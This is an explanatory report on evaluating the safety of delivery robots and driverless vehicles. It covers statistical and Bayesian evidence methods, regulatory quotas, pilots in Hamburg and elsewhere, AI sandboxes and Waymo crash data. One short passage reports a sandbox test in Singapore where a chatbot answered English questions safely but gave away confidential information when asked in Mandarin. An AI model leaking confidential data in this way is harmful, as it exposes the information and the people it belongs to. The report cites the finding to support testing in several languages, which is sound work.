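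A safety case, which California already expects from driverless car companies, brings different kinds of evidence together in one argument. As Koopman (2025) defines it, the argument covers only one use of the system in one setting. For a delivery robot, the main claim might be that it will not seriously injure anyone on a given route. The supporting claims would be that it detects people in time, with track tests as evidence, that a separate scanner stops it if detection fails, and that it stops safely if it loses its connection. The argument has to connect these claims, because the scanner is a poor backup if, for instance, glare blinds it and the camera at the same time.

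The UK's nuclear regulator already combines arguments in this way, asking for evidence of high-quality development and, separately, for independent checks that include statistical testing. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment*, similarly propose combining testing, engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture.

A safety case can justify a test long before the robot has driven millions of kilometres, but it can also be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples, both of which experts had assessed thoroughly before operation began. The company usually writes the safety case, and a reviewer can overlook a missing hazard more easily than a wrong number. Driving on the real route is still necessary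 because it can expose errors that both the company and the reviewer missed in the safety case.

### Why a good result may not carry over

The bound of 3 divided by the exposure describes future operation only if nothing relevant changes, and widening a test almost always changes something. In a message that Jones quotes, Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher in London, agrees that the assumption of no change is normally wrong. He still finds the calculation useful, because a claim that fails under ideal conditions will also fail under real ones.

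A test may have had no accidents because the person supervising the robot prevented them. Suppose a robot would have a collision every 100 km on average if left alone, and an employee who walks beside it prevents 98 out of 100. Together they have one collision per 5,000 km on average, so they have a 50% chance of completing 3,500 km without any. The company then replaces the employee with a remote supervisor who prevents only 80 out of 100. Over the next 3,500 km, it should expect seven collisions, compared with 35 if no one supervised the robot.

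The employee would have stepped in about 34 times during the test without accidents, which was already a warning. If the permit required reports only of accidents, these interventions would have gone unreported. Counting interventions is not enough either, because a nervous employee may stop the robot when there is no danger. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, point out that a safe outcome after braking does not show that the braking was necessary. An assessor has to use the data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, and the result depends on assumptions, such as whether a pedestrian would have stepped aside.

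Salako and Muhammad also show that the log needs to record whether a safety monitor failed by missing a danger or by braking for no reason. If it records only that the monitor failed, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously.

A good safety record may not hold after a software update, even if the update reduces the robot's errors overall. Suppose a robot overlooks 1,000 pedestrians in a million encounters, and its supervisor catches all but 10 of these errors. An update removes 600 of the errors that the supervisor used to catch, but adds 50 that are invisible on the supervisor's screen. The robot now overlooks only 450 pedestrians, but the number that both robot and supervisor miss has risen from 10 to 60. This is why nobody can estimate how effective a safety monitor is without considering the particular vehicle it monitors, as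 Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) note in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*.

A new area may contain more of whatever causes accidents. If the danger is mainly at driveways, exposure should be measured in driveways rather than kilometres. A robot that passed 3,500 driveways in 3,500 km has a bound of one accident per 1,170 driveways. In a district with five driveways per kilometre, this becomes one accident per 234 km. If the robot drove only 100 of its 3,500 km in the dark, the bound for driving in the dark is one accident per 33 km. *CUBICS* (2026) describes a method that estimates a separate failure probability for each such situation, although each estimate is then based on less data.

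It also helps to know why the robot behaved well. In *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) argue that certification sometimes has to consider the reasons for a system's action as well as the action itself. A robot may stop before a junction because it has recognised a car, or because a hedge there confuses its sensors. It looks safe in the first district either way, but only the ability to recognise cars will protect people in the next.

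Finally, the company may have chosen a favourable moment to stop. It could end a test in October, before the evenings become dark and the pavements icy. It could also restart the count after each accident on the grounds that it has fixed the fault. A robot that averages one accident per 1,000 km has only a 3% chance of completing a single 3,500 km test without an accident. If the company drives 20,000 km and may present any clean stretch of 3,500 km, the chance rises to 44%. An authority can prevent this fairly easily by setting the distance or end date in advance and requiring the company to report every kilometre driven.

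### Conservative Bayesian inference

By the time a robot reaches the street, its developer should have checked the software, run simulations and driven the robot on a track. The bound of 3 divided by the exposure ignores this evidence, but Bayesian inference can include it. Before the test, an assessor states how probable different accident rates are, then updates these probabilities using the test result. Normally the assessor has to give a probability for every possible rate, which hardly anyone can justify. When a test has produced few accidents or none, these invented probabilities can determine the conclusion.

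Strigini, Bev Littlewood, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference, a version that requires much less. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) observed that experts can rarely be certain of a safety claim. The assessor therefore states only a partial belief, and the method derives the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with it.

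Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a delivery robot meets its design goal of at most one accident per 100,000 km, but has no opinion on how high the accident rate is if the robot misses that goal. The authority wants to know whether the rate is below one per 1,000 km.

Many sets of probabilities fit this belief. For a test without accidents, the worst one puts the whole 90% on a rate of exactly one per 100,000 km, the highest that still meets the goal, and the other 10% on a rate just above one per 1,000 km. Assuming a much higher rate for that 10%, such as one per 10 km, would be less cautious. A robot that dangerous would almost certainly have had an accident during the test, whereas a robot with the lower rate could more easily have avoided one.

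Bayes' rule then compares how well the two rates explain n kilometres without an accident:

confidence = 0.9 × e^(−n/100,000) / (0.9 × e^(−n/100,000) + 0.1 × e^(−n/1,000))

The result reaches 95% after about 755 km. The table shows the distance needed for other starting beliefs and for a stricter limit, with the same design goal.

| Confidence in the design goal before the test | Limit of one accident per 1,000 km | Limit of one accident per 10,000 km |
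|---|---|---|
| 90% | 755 km | 8,300 km |
| 50% | 2,970 km | 32,700 km |
| 10% | 5,190 km | 57,100 km |
| Not used (3 / exposure) | 3,000 km | 30,000 km |

Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's problem. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million. For industrial or farm vehicles in restricted areas, where a less strict target may be acceptable, the required distance can fall below 1,000 miles.

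An assessor's confidence after a small test often comes mostly from what they believed before it. If the limit is one accident per 10,000 km and the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the limit is met, 3,500 km without an accident raises that confidence only to 92.5%. Strigini recalls that he and Littlewood made the same point in 1993 about airliners, whose flights before certification added almost nothing to confidence that an accident would happen less than once in a billion hours.

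The source of the 90% therefore matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues suggest starting from the share of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved safe. Such a history exists for simple emergency braking systems but hardly for software that has learned to recognise pedestrians. Expert confidence also has a mixed record. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini mention that the early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, despite expensive development. A company that wants a permit has a strong incentive to choose 90% over 50%. An authority could protect itself by repeating the calculation with several starting beliefs and asking what evidence justifies the highest.

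A single accident sharply lowers confidence in a robot's safety. With a 90% starting belief and a limit of one accident per 1,000 km, 3,500 km without an accident would raise confidence that the robot meets the limit to 99.7%. One accident over the same distance would reduce it to 74% or less, because a robot that met its design goal would very rarely have an accident so soon.

An assumption that is conservative for one question may be far too optimistic for another. Before any driving, there is a 10% chance that the robot is bad. If a bad robot has just over one accident per 1,000 km, the expected number of accidents in the first 1,000 km is about 0.1. If a bad robot instead has an accident every 10 km, the expected number is 10. An authority that wants to predict the number of injuries therefore cannot reuse the assumptions from the calculation above.

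Zhao and colleagues extended the method to cover cars that move to a new city or get a new software version. Suppose the cars have completed the 69 million miles in the first city. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous, no further testing is necessary. If the assessor is 99% sure, the cars need another 19 million miles without a death in the second city. At 80%, they need 170 million, more than twice as many as in the first. The second city can require more driving because the assessor had direct evidence that the design goal was met in the first city but only believes that the second is no worse, and it takes many miles to remove a 20% doubt.

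### Letting each stage justify the next

An authority deciding on the next six months doesn't need to know the robot's lifetime accident rate. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini therefore ask only how much more the robot can operate, after a given amount of operation without an accident, before the risk of one exceeds an agreed level.

The simplest version starts from the probability that the robot's design contains no dangerous fault. For example, 82 of 100 designs might have no such fault and 18 might have one. Each design drives 1,000 km. In roughly the worst case, a faulty design has a 50% chance of completing this stage without an accident, so 9 of the 18 pass along with the 82 good ones. Over the next 1,000 km, half of these 9 have an accident, which is 4.5 of the 91 remaining designs, or about 5%. A starting confidence of 82% and one stage without accidents therefore justify 95% confidence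 that a second stage of equal length will also be free of accidents.

The worst case is again a design of intermediate danger, because very dangerous designs would have failed in the first stage and nearly harmless ones would probably pass the second as well. The table applies the results of Bishop and colleagues to a first stage of 3,500 km.

| Starting confidence that there is no dangerous fault | Next stage, as a multiple of past operation | Next stage after 3,500 km |
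|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 | 140 km |
| 50% | 0.2 | 700 km |
| 72% | 0.5 | 1,750 km |
| 82% | 1 | 3,500 km |
| 92% | 5 | 17,500 km |

If the second stage also goes well, it adds to the record of past operation, so the third stage can be longer too. The authority should agree on the allowance for further operation in kilometres or hours rather than calendar months, because a growing fleet uses it up faster. In one example, five vehicles operate for 24 months, or 120 vehicle-months. With a starting confidence of 92%, this justifies another 600 vehicle-months. That would last the same five vehicles ten years, but only about ten months if ten vehicles join every month.

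The method makes several strong assumptions. It assumes that the system could be completely free of dangerous faults, which is plausible for a simple machine on a fenced site but hardly for a robot that relies on machine learning among pedestrians. Bishop and colleagues suggest replacing "no fault" with "a very low accident rate", which works only if the planned distance is short enough that an accident at that rate would be very unlikely. The vehicle and its surroundings must also stay the same, unless the company can show that changes have not made the vehicle less safe. A company that moves its supervisors from the pavement to a control room has changed the system, so it cannot simply carry over its allowance. After a single mishap, this version of the method gives no confidence in further operation.

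Koopman rejects the approach more fundamentally. *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), the summary of a talk, argues that a company exposes the public to undue risk if it uses early testing without accidents as evidence that further testing is safe. *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) adds that testing without a driver is unsafe and that proceeding in stages will not fix this. Koopman would instead expand a test as the safety case becomes stronger.

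The two sides disagree only in part, since both need good evidence from before the test. The table allows an authority with 7% confidence just 140 km, so under this method a little luck cannot turn a weak safety case into a large deployment. Koopman's objection is strongest where a company assumes a high starting confidence without justifying it, then uses the formula to make the assumption look scientific.

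### A quota that rises with the regulator's confidence

These methods assume that the authority and the company know the same things, but the company sees every near miss, while the authority sees only what the company reports. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) studies what a regulator should do when it doesn't know what the company may learn.

In their model, a company develops or deploys a technology that may prove beneficial or harmful. The company learns which as it proceeds, and decides when to stop. It always wants to go at least as far as the regulator would with the same information, for example because other people bear some of the harm. The regulator can charge the company according to how far it goes, and looks for the charge that gives the best result in the worst case, whatever the company learns.

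The answer is a fixed fee and a hard quota on the number of robots. Below the quota, the company pays nothing extra for another robot, so the fee does not distort its response to bad news. The company is keener to continue than the regulator, so if the company wants to stop, the regulator would too. The regulator cannot tell excellent evidence from mild optimism, so the company must stop at the quota even when its evidence is excellent and stopping seems wasteful. Without a quota, the possible loss to the public may have no limit. The danger is greatest when harm is rare and severe, because each month without a disaster makes the company a little more confident, perhaps just enough to continue.

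An example adapted from the paper shows how the quota depends on confidence that the technology is safe. Suppose each robot earns the company 1 unit if the technology is safe and costs it 4 if it is not. The regulator counts the same gains and losses, plus a harm to the public of 0.1 times the square of the number of robots if the technology is unsafe. At 90% confidence, each robot brings the company an expected 0.5 units, so the company would like as many as possible. The combined expected benefit to company and regulator from N robots is N − 0.01N², which is highest at 50, so the quota would be 50. At 95% confidence it would be 150, and at 80% it would be zero.

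Koh and Sanguanmoo find that when the regulator also learns over time, the best quota changes with the regulator's own confidence. It should not depend on the company's optimism, because every company would then claim to be optimistic. For a robot test, this supports raising the permitted number or distance at planned reviews and lowering it after bad news.

The quota of 50 maximises the combined benefit because the regulator collects the company's expected gain, 25 units, as a fee. A town that charges only a small administrative fee would do better with 25 robots in this example. The model also treats development as irreversible. That assumption fits knowledge of how to build a weapon better than it fits a robot permit, which an authority can suspend, although suspension cannot reverse an injury. The model's fee and quota do not depend on whether harm occurs, whereas a robot company may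 have to pay compensation after an accident, which gives it another reason to be careful.

The model assumes that the regulator learns by a known process that the company cannot manipulate. This is its most serious simplification for a robot test, because most of the data in a real test come from the company, which will get a larger quota if it leaves out unfavorable results. If the quota rises with the regulator's confidence, the regulator therefore needs independent access to the logs, including records of the interventions that prevented accidents.

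## What small pilots and sandbox programmes have shown

In 2016 the authorities in Hamburg let Hermes, a German parcel company, test delivery robots on public pavements without formally requiring it to report to them during the test. The authorities relied on the police to tell them about accidents and complaints. Most pilots produce little more than a press release, but this one is well documented because the federal economics ministry later paid for a case study of it.

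### Three robots in Hamburg

Hermes had wanted for years to automate the last stretch of parcel delivery, and in early 2016 it approached Starship, an Estonian-British robot maker. From 9 September 2016 to 31 March 2017, three Starship robots made deliveries from parcel shops in the districts of Volksdorf, Harvestehude and Ottensen. Each robot carried at most two small parcels per trip, which customers would otherwise have collected themselves. Customers who had signed up chose a 15-minute delivery window and opened the robot's lid with a link sent to their phone.

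Brandt, Böker and colleagues report in *Fallstudie* that the city first had to decide how to classify the robot. It chose to treat it as a motor vehicle, which by law has to use the road and signal before turning, and then exempted it from both rules. The speed limit of 6 km/h also kept the robot outside the federal registration regulation, which applies only to faster vehicles.

The permit confined the robots to within 3 km of each shop and to pavements at least 1 m wide, with no slope steeper than 6%. They could drive only in daylight between 9:00 and 17:00, and not in fog or heavy rain. An operator in Tallinn watched and controlled them over the internet, while a companion walked beside each robot and stayed in contact with the control centre. Either could intervene at once. Before a robot crossed a road, the companion had to make a check and the control centre had to give clearance. At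 traffic lights, it had to cross at 4.3 km/h or more, presumably to get across before the lights changed.

If the internet connection failed, the companion had to move the robot out of the way of traffic. An unaccompanied robot would have to stop safely by itself, so the pilot provided little evidence on this function, which is probably the most important one for remote supervision.

The participants agreed that one accident, meaning any unintended traffic event that caused more than trivial injury or damage, would end the project immediately. Many later tests lack such a clear exit rule. But the rule was poorly suited to a project with no reporting duty, because a company that expects to lose its whole project over a scratched car has a reason to settle quietly with the owner.

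The authorities learned of no accidents or complaints, but the robots drove only 3,500 km, too little to rule out a fairly high accident rate. Each robot averaged roughly 6 km a day, or one trip to the edge of the area and back. Hermes put its costs at about €100,000 including staff, or nearly €29 per kilometre.

The authorities had wanted to know how the robots would share narrow pavements with pedestrians, including people with walking frames and prams. The lack of complaints is mildly encouraging, but few people call the police because a robot made them step aside. The companions also answered questions from passers-by and may have calmed some who were annoyed.

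### What the Hamburg pilot left open

Brandt and colleagues rate the pilot's technical feasibility, customer acceptance and safety positively, but criticise it as an experiment. No researchers accompanied it, and nobody evaluated whether the permit's conditions were the right ones. Several features of the test also left the most interesting questions unexamined. The last column of the table goes somewhat beyond the case study's list.

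| Feature of the test | What it left open |
|---|---|
| Daylight and good weather only | Whether the robot and pedestrians would notice each other in the dark, and what lights it would need |
| A companion on every trip | How often the operator in Tallinn alone would have reacted too late |
| Customers who had volunteered | Whether people without a special interest in robots would use the service |
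| A mobile network too slow for live mapping | How the robots would perform with a map that updates during the trip |

The robots uploaded their mapping data once a day instead, and even these 10 to 20 gigabytes sometimes overloaded the network.

Some of these weaknesses would have taken a long time to avoid. By the case study's estimate, defining the research questions, inviting bids and choosing a research team would have taken five to six months, almost as long as the test itself. The whole approval process took three months, which the authorities considered fast and Hermes considered slow. It would have been simpler to require Hermes to log every intervention by the companion and the operator. This would have needed no tender, and it would have produced the figures that matter most for deciding whether to remove the companion.

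The short hours kept the number of deliveries low, but Hermes said that longer hours would not have changed its conclusion. The short hours were a bigger drawback for the authorities, who had questions about lighting and safety in the dark.

Hermes ended the pilot for commercial reasons. A delivery van is profitable because it carries many parcels on one tour, and the robot could carry only two. Customers were hardly willing to pay extra, and retailers saw no advantage. Hermes expected the robot to be commercially unviable even without companions, so the safety record did not affect the decision.

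Starship turned to local shops and restaurants, where single deliveries make more sense. For these follow-up tests, Hamburg lifted the earlier limits and let robots operate at any hour throughout the city until the end of 2018. The authorities saved everyone time by reusing much of the old permit text and requiring only a new technical report, which was needed because Starship had introduced new models. The first permit had forbidden driving in the dark, so the 3,500 km driven under it could not justify driving at night. The decision to allow night driving must have had another basis, such as trust in the company or the continued use of other safeguards.

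The authorities did learn where the law had gaps. Hamburg persuaded the transport officials of the German states to raise the question of unaccompanied robots with the federal transport ministry. The ministry then commissioned its road research institute, BASt, to study the legal obstacles. Starship returned to Hamburg with a new pilot project in October 2025. By then Japan had a general law for pavement robots, while Germany was still issuing individual permits.

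### An inspection robot, a tractor and medical drones

Other pilots with similar names have studied quite different questions. The Innovation Sandbox for AI is a Swiss programme in which officials, researchers and companies work together on regulatory problems. It worked on ANYmal, a four-legged robot from the Zurich company ANYbotics. ANYmal inspects industrial plants, including some with a risk of explosion. The resulting report, the Canton of Zurich's *Autonomous inspection robots*, is mainly a guide to European product law and to managing AI within a company.

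The sandbox team compared two legal strategies. In the first, ANYbotics would argue that its robot is not a high-risk AI system. In one version of this argument, the team reasoned that the machine learning that steers the robot around obstacles does not guarantee a safety function, because nobody can yet verify its safety, and so needs no outside assessment on that ground. If regulators accepted this, a manufacturer could escape scrutiny because its software is hard to check. The team considered the arguments for the first strategy "not very robust".

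It recommended the second strategy, which treats the robot as high-risk and has an independent body certify its on-board computer under the EU Machinery Regulation. The team preferred an examination of one sample robot to an assessment of the company's whole quality system, partly because a quality-system assessment brings unannounced audits. But a substantial change to the robot would require a new examination, and ANYbotics updates its system every quarter. The guide lists frequent updates as a disadvantage of this procedure but does not resolve the conflict.

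The project probably saved ANYbotics a good deal of legal work, and other manufacturers can use the guide for free. The EU has since changed the AI Act's rules for machinery, so parts of the analysis are out of date, but the recommended route through machinery law still looks sensible. A compliance project like this offers little to a plant operator who wants to know how often the robot falls down a staircase or misses a leak.

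California's experiment with driverless tractors involved machines at work. The state's workplace-safety rules require, with narrow exceptions, an operator at the controls of a self-propelled farm machine while it is moving. The state can grant an employer a temporary variance for an approved experiment, and the manufacturer Monarch Tractor obtained one for driverless tractors. In 2022, however, the state's safety standards board rejected Monarch's petition to change the general rule.

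When a farm tests a robotic tractor, the people at risk are mostly employees. The farm can train them and keep them out of the rows where the tractor is working, which a town can't do with pedestrians. These precautions make the test safer, but a good season with trained staff is limited evidence that the tractor would be safe on a farm that hires new pickers every week. Employees may also find it harder to refuse to take part than customers in a parcel delivery trial.

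Drone trials for Britain's National Health Service (NHS) had the most impressive results of these pilots. Satellite Applications Catapult's *Britain's Drone Economy is Stuck Between Trial and Take-Off* (2026) reports that they cut delivery times for urgent medical items by up to 85% and costs by 28% on average. The 85% is the best result rather than the typical one, but even half that reduction could matter for a blood sample. Carbon dioxide emissions per delivery were 98.4% lower than with courier vans.

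These figures show whether the service is worth having, the test that the Hermes pilot failed, but not whether drones can safely share the sky with other aircraft. British trials have often taken place in temporary danger areas, which *Britain's Future Flight revolution stalled by red tape* (sUAS News, 2026) criticises as unlike the airspace of normal operations. If the organisers keep other aircraft out, the absence of a collision with one is little evidence that drones would be safe in shared airspace.

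A planned trial in Lancashire will test how different drone operators share airspace. According to AVweb's *UK CAA Awards Grant For BVLOS Drone Ops Research*, the delivery companies Wing and Manna and the county's fire service will take part in overlapping flights beyond the pilot's line of sight. The partners want to find out whether their systems work together and who gives way to whom, which a single operator could not test alone.

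### How many AI sandboxes exist

Evaluations of whole programmes could in principle correct for the peculiarities of individual pilots, but even counting the programmes is difficult. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust* cites a count of more than 60 sandboxes for AI, data and technology worldwide by February 2025. These do not necessarily all involve an authority supervising tests, because the Datasphere Initiative, which made the count, also uses "sandbox" for "operational" sandboxes, which give companies a controlled place to work with data.

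Marcelin (2026) reports in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a European Parliamentary Research Service briefing, that Spain was the only EU member state with an AI sandbox in operation in August 2025. Five member states were setting one up, four had announced that they would, and sixteen had not communicated any plans. These figures cover only 26 of the 27 member states.

The figures come from the legal scholar Deirdre Ahern and are more than a year old. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (summer 2026) still used them to argue that the EU's programme was stalling. The EU did have to postpone its deadline by a year, to August 2027, which partly supports the argument, but the count was already out of date. The OECD describes a sandbox in Luxembourg that brings together 11 authorities and innovation bodies, and Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes* mentions European pilots with room for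 up to 90 use cases between October 2025 and June 2026. The number of working sandboxes has therefore probably grown, although a pilot that gives companies advice may not meet the AI Act's definition.

### Spain's first cohort

Spain received 44 applications for its sandbox and deliberately selected 12 high-risk systems from different sectors. The list in Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025) includes software that ranks applicants on a job site, a facial recognition system for crowds, an age check for vending machines and a program that telephones patients to monitor their health. None of the 12 is a robot. The only entry under "machinery" is an Airbus web application that answers workers' questions about operating instructions.

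The programme began in April 2025 and had three phases. Participants first received training and advice on their legal duties, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally got help with compliance. The English version of the ministry's closing statement, *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), describes the last phase as "verification of compliance", while the Spanish original mentions only support. The difference matters to buyers of these systems because support does not mean that an authority has checked the result.

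Eleven of the twelve systems completed the programme, and their makers received diplomas in June 2026. The ministry's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026) does not explain what happened to the twelfth, and it gives no findings for individual systems, such as error rates before and after the changes. The completion rate may be high because the programme chose its participants well, or because it set no test that they could fail.

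The sandbox's main product is a set of guides. The ministry's *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025) lists two introductory guides and thirteen technical ones, on subjects such as risk management, data governance and cybersecurity, with checklists for each obligation. The guides are not binding and do not replace the official standards, but companies could use them while those standards were unfinished. Because the authorities published them, companies outside the sandbox also benefit, which was not the case with Hamburg's permit. A robot maker can use the guides to organise its paperwork, but they do not advise on braking distances or on how many machines one person can watch.

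The government also drew on the experience in an AI bill it approved in May 2026. The bill lets supervisory authorities set up further sandboxes in their own sectors, and requires the authorities responsible for policy in those sectors and for fundamental rights to take part. A sandbox for machines, run by an authority with expertise in them, would be a more relevant test of the model for robots.

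A programme in Singapore paired 17 companies that used AI with 16 specialist testers. One chatbot handled English questions safely but gave away confidential information when someone asked in Mandarin. The OECD notes that this showed the need to test in several languages. A similarly specific and useful finding for delivery robots would be that a model stops for adults but not for wheelchairs. Every other authority could then immediately add wheelchairs to its own test.

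### Rules for entry, testing and exit

Claudio Novelli and colleagues, whose work Marcelin summarises, divide a sandbox into what happens before, during and after the test. Before the test, the authority needs entry rules that admit products at different stages of development but treat them differently, because a company with a prototype needs help with its design and one with a nearly finished product needs to know whether it complies. During the test, the authority must choose how realistic the conditions and the oversight should be. Afterwards, the sandbox should have a defined exit process, with a simpler conformity assessment for products that have done well.

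Test conditions need to be realistic enough to justify a simpler assessment at the end, but not so strict that hardly anyone applies and the authority learns little. According to the OECD, Korea has found that excessive safety requirements can discourage small companies from taking part. The OECD recommends safeguards in proportion to the risk, but for a heavy robot among pedestrians, even these may be more than some companies can afford.

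In a legal study of Spanish sandboxes, Ponce Solé (2026) warns that close cooperation between regulators and companies can lead to regulatory capture, distorted competition and a lack of transparency. Hamburg illustrates the risk of capture. Its economic authority regarded the robot pilot as a flagship project that would help the city's bid to host a world congress on transport technology. The interior authority was responsible for the permit, and this separation gave some protection against capture.

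German law also gives competitors some protection. Brandt and colleagues explain that an authority that has granted one exemption may not refuse a comparable application without an objective reason. But this binds only authorities in the same state, so a company in Bavaria cannot rely on a permit granted in Hamburg. Companies can also exploit this fragmentation by applying where the rules are loosest, as both Marcelin and the OECD fear. A delivery company could do so fairly easily, because it can choose among hundreds of towns.

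Small authorities are also likely to have the fewest experts. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies capacity as one of three main challenges for member states, along with coordination and making sandboxes attractive to companies. Marcelin cites a World Bank warning that administrative burdens and a lack of resources could outweigh a sandbox's benefits.

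The evidence that sandboxes work comes mostly from finance, where studies suggest they reduced legal uncertainty and helped participating firms attract more venture capital. Part of this effect may be selection, because promising firms chosen by an authority are likely to do well even without a sandbox. More investment also doesn't show that a product is safe.

The OECD proposes other measures of success, including a shorter time to market for compliant products, clearer regulation and actual changes to laws and standards. All three could improve even if robots injured more people. A programme for robots would therefore also need to record interventions, near misses and injuries per hour, and publish the figures in the same form for each company. The Brussels Times reported that the Council of the EU's recommendation of December 2026 encourages joint guidance on how to evaluate sandboxes.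 These safety measures would belong in that guidance.

### Pilots that lead to more pilots

Britain's drone trials have become the standard example of experiments that do not lead to routine use. The government's Future Flight Challenge invested up to £125 million, and industry added £175 million. Yet the Satellite Applications Catapult, an innovation centre for satellite technology, describes almost every commercial drone flight in the country as an exception to the ordinary rules. The government's target for routine flights beyond the pilot's line of sight is 2027.

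According to the Catapult, a drone operator obtains a closed area of airspace for a few months, flies in it alone and gathers evidence about its own drone. When the trial ends, the closure lapses, and the next operator needs a new application and risk assessment. Because only one company flies at a time, nobody learns how far apart different companies' drones have to stay. Investors are reluctant to pay for a fleet that may lose its airspace in a few months, so many companies never log enough flying hours to convince the regulator.

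The Catapult has an interest in this diagnosis because it runs a drone test centre, but its proposal for more test sites is reasonable. A company that measures how much wind and rain its drone can withstand at a recognised site can use the data in any later application, even after a trial ends. The comparison with other countries is weaker. American approvals for flights beyond line of sight rose from 1,229 in 2020 to 26,870 in 2023, but we would need to know what happened on those flights to judge whether the authorities were right to approve them.

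The official evaluation of the programme is unlikely to settle the matter. Its annexes, from UKRI (2025), the British research funding agency, describe a survey of businesses and academics about their behaviour and perceptions. The evaluators invited every applicant they had contact details for, including those who did not get funding or never finished applying. This allows a rough comparison, which a survey of the winners alone would not. But the winners presumably had stronger projects to begin with, and a survey of perceptions cannot establish whether any trial made a later flight safer or easier to approve.

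Since early 2026, drones have carried urgent samples across south-west London as a regular service. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Regulator sets out vision for scaling drone operations across UK airspace* describes the regulator's published plan for moving from isolated trials to widespread commercial flights alongside crewed aircraft. Shared airspace would let companies learn from one another's flights.

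A pilot that ends without a permanent service has not necessarily failed. Hermes learned for about €100,000 that parcel robots did not suit its business, which was much cheaper than buying a fleet first. Starship could look for customers who need single deliveries. If pilots always led to expansion, it would suggest that nobody was prepared to accept a negative result.

This defence works best when others can learn from the rejection. Hermes did not have to explain its decision, and without the ministry's case study the next parcel company might have spent the same money to reach the same conclusion. Brandt and colleagues also think that researchers could have pointed out the economic limits earlier. Comparing two parcels per trip with a full van did not require a six-month pavement trial.

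The authority also learns little about safety when a company gives up. The Hamburg robots stopped because they did not make money, so it remained unclear whether they could operate without a companion. Repeating a pilot is worthwhile if it tests such a question, for example by keeping the route and the robot the same while the companion first walks 20 m behind, then waits at the corner, then stays at the shop. In Regenstauf, ten years after the Hamburg robots set out, an employee again walks beside the machine. That is sensible for a new and heavier robot on its first public route, but a log of interventions from Hamburg could at least have helped Innok plan how to gather the evidence it needs.

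## Safety records of large robot fleets

The three Hamburg robots covered 3,500 km in almost seven months. Waymo reports that its taxis had covered 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with nobody at the wheel in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. Enough injuries occur over that distance for an analyst to measure a crash rate instead of only setting an upper limit on it. Finding a fair human rate for comparison is harder.

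### Crash rates of driverless taxis and human drivers

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most recent outside comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, supported the study. It covers about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars had 64 crashes serious enough that a person would probably have reported them to the police, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%.

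The newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers is Waymo's own 2025 study, which covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the study's main result as 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. Waymo has since applied similar methods to its full 271.3 million miles and reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 that human drivers would have had. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be from 85% to 99%.

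| Crash type | Teoh and colleagues: Waymo's rate if the human rate is 1 (95% interval) | Waymo: actual injury crashes / number expected from human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) | 183 / 1,024 |
| Side impact or intersection | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) | 15 / 404 |
| Front-to-rear | 0.30 (0.19–0.47) | 88 / 169 |
| Single vehicle | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) | 2 / 72 |
| Pedestrian | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) | 7 / 93 |
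| Cyclist | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) | 9 / 65 |
| Motorcyclist | 0.40 (0.06–2.81) | 8 / 43 |

The two columns use different definitions, but together they show how data from more miles reduces uncertainty. Based on three cyclist crashes in 50 million miles, Waymo's cars could have had such crashes anywhere from a third as often to nearly four times as often as human drivers. Waymo's later count makes the comparison fairly clear, if its human baseline is right.

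Nearly half of the remaining injury crashes are front-to-rear. In crashes between two vehicles, Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead only twice, a rate 91% below the human one. Other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 13 times, which is 40% below the human rate, but the confidence interval includes no difference. It would be useful to know whether Waymo's cars brake when other drivers don't expect it.

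*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of crash rates, so it needs no mileage data and can include companies that publish none. In rear-end crashes, the automated car was standing still 52% of the time, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. This is some evidence against needless stopping, but little evidence about abrupt braking. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path made up a much smaller share of crashes for automated cars than for human drivers, which agrees with the rate studies.

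### Choosing the crashes and the human baseline

Companies have had to report much more minor collisions than those drivers report to the police. The IIHS data contain 372 incidents with Waymo's driverless cars on public roads, or 7.4 per million miles. A simple count would therefore make the cars look almost twice as dangerous as human drivers. Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or company name on it. They kept only the 64 incidents that met this test.

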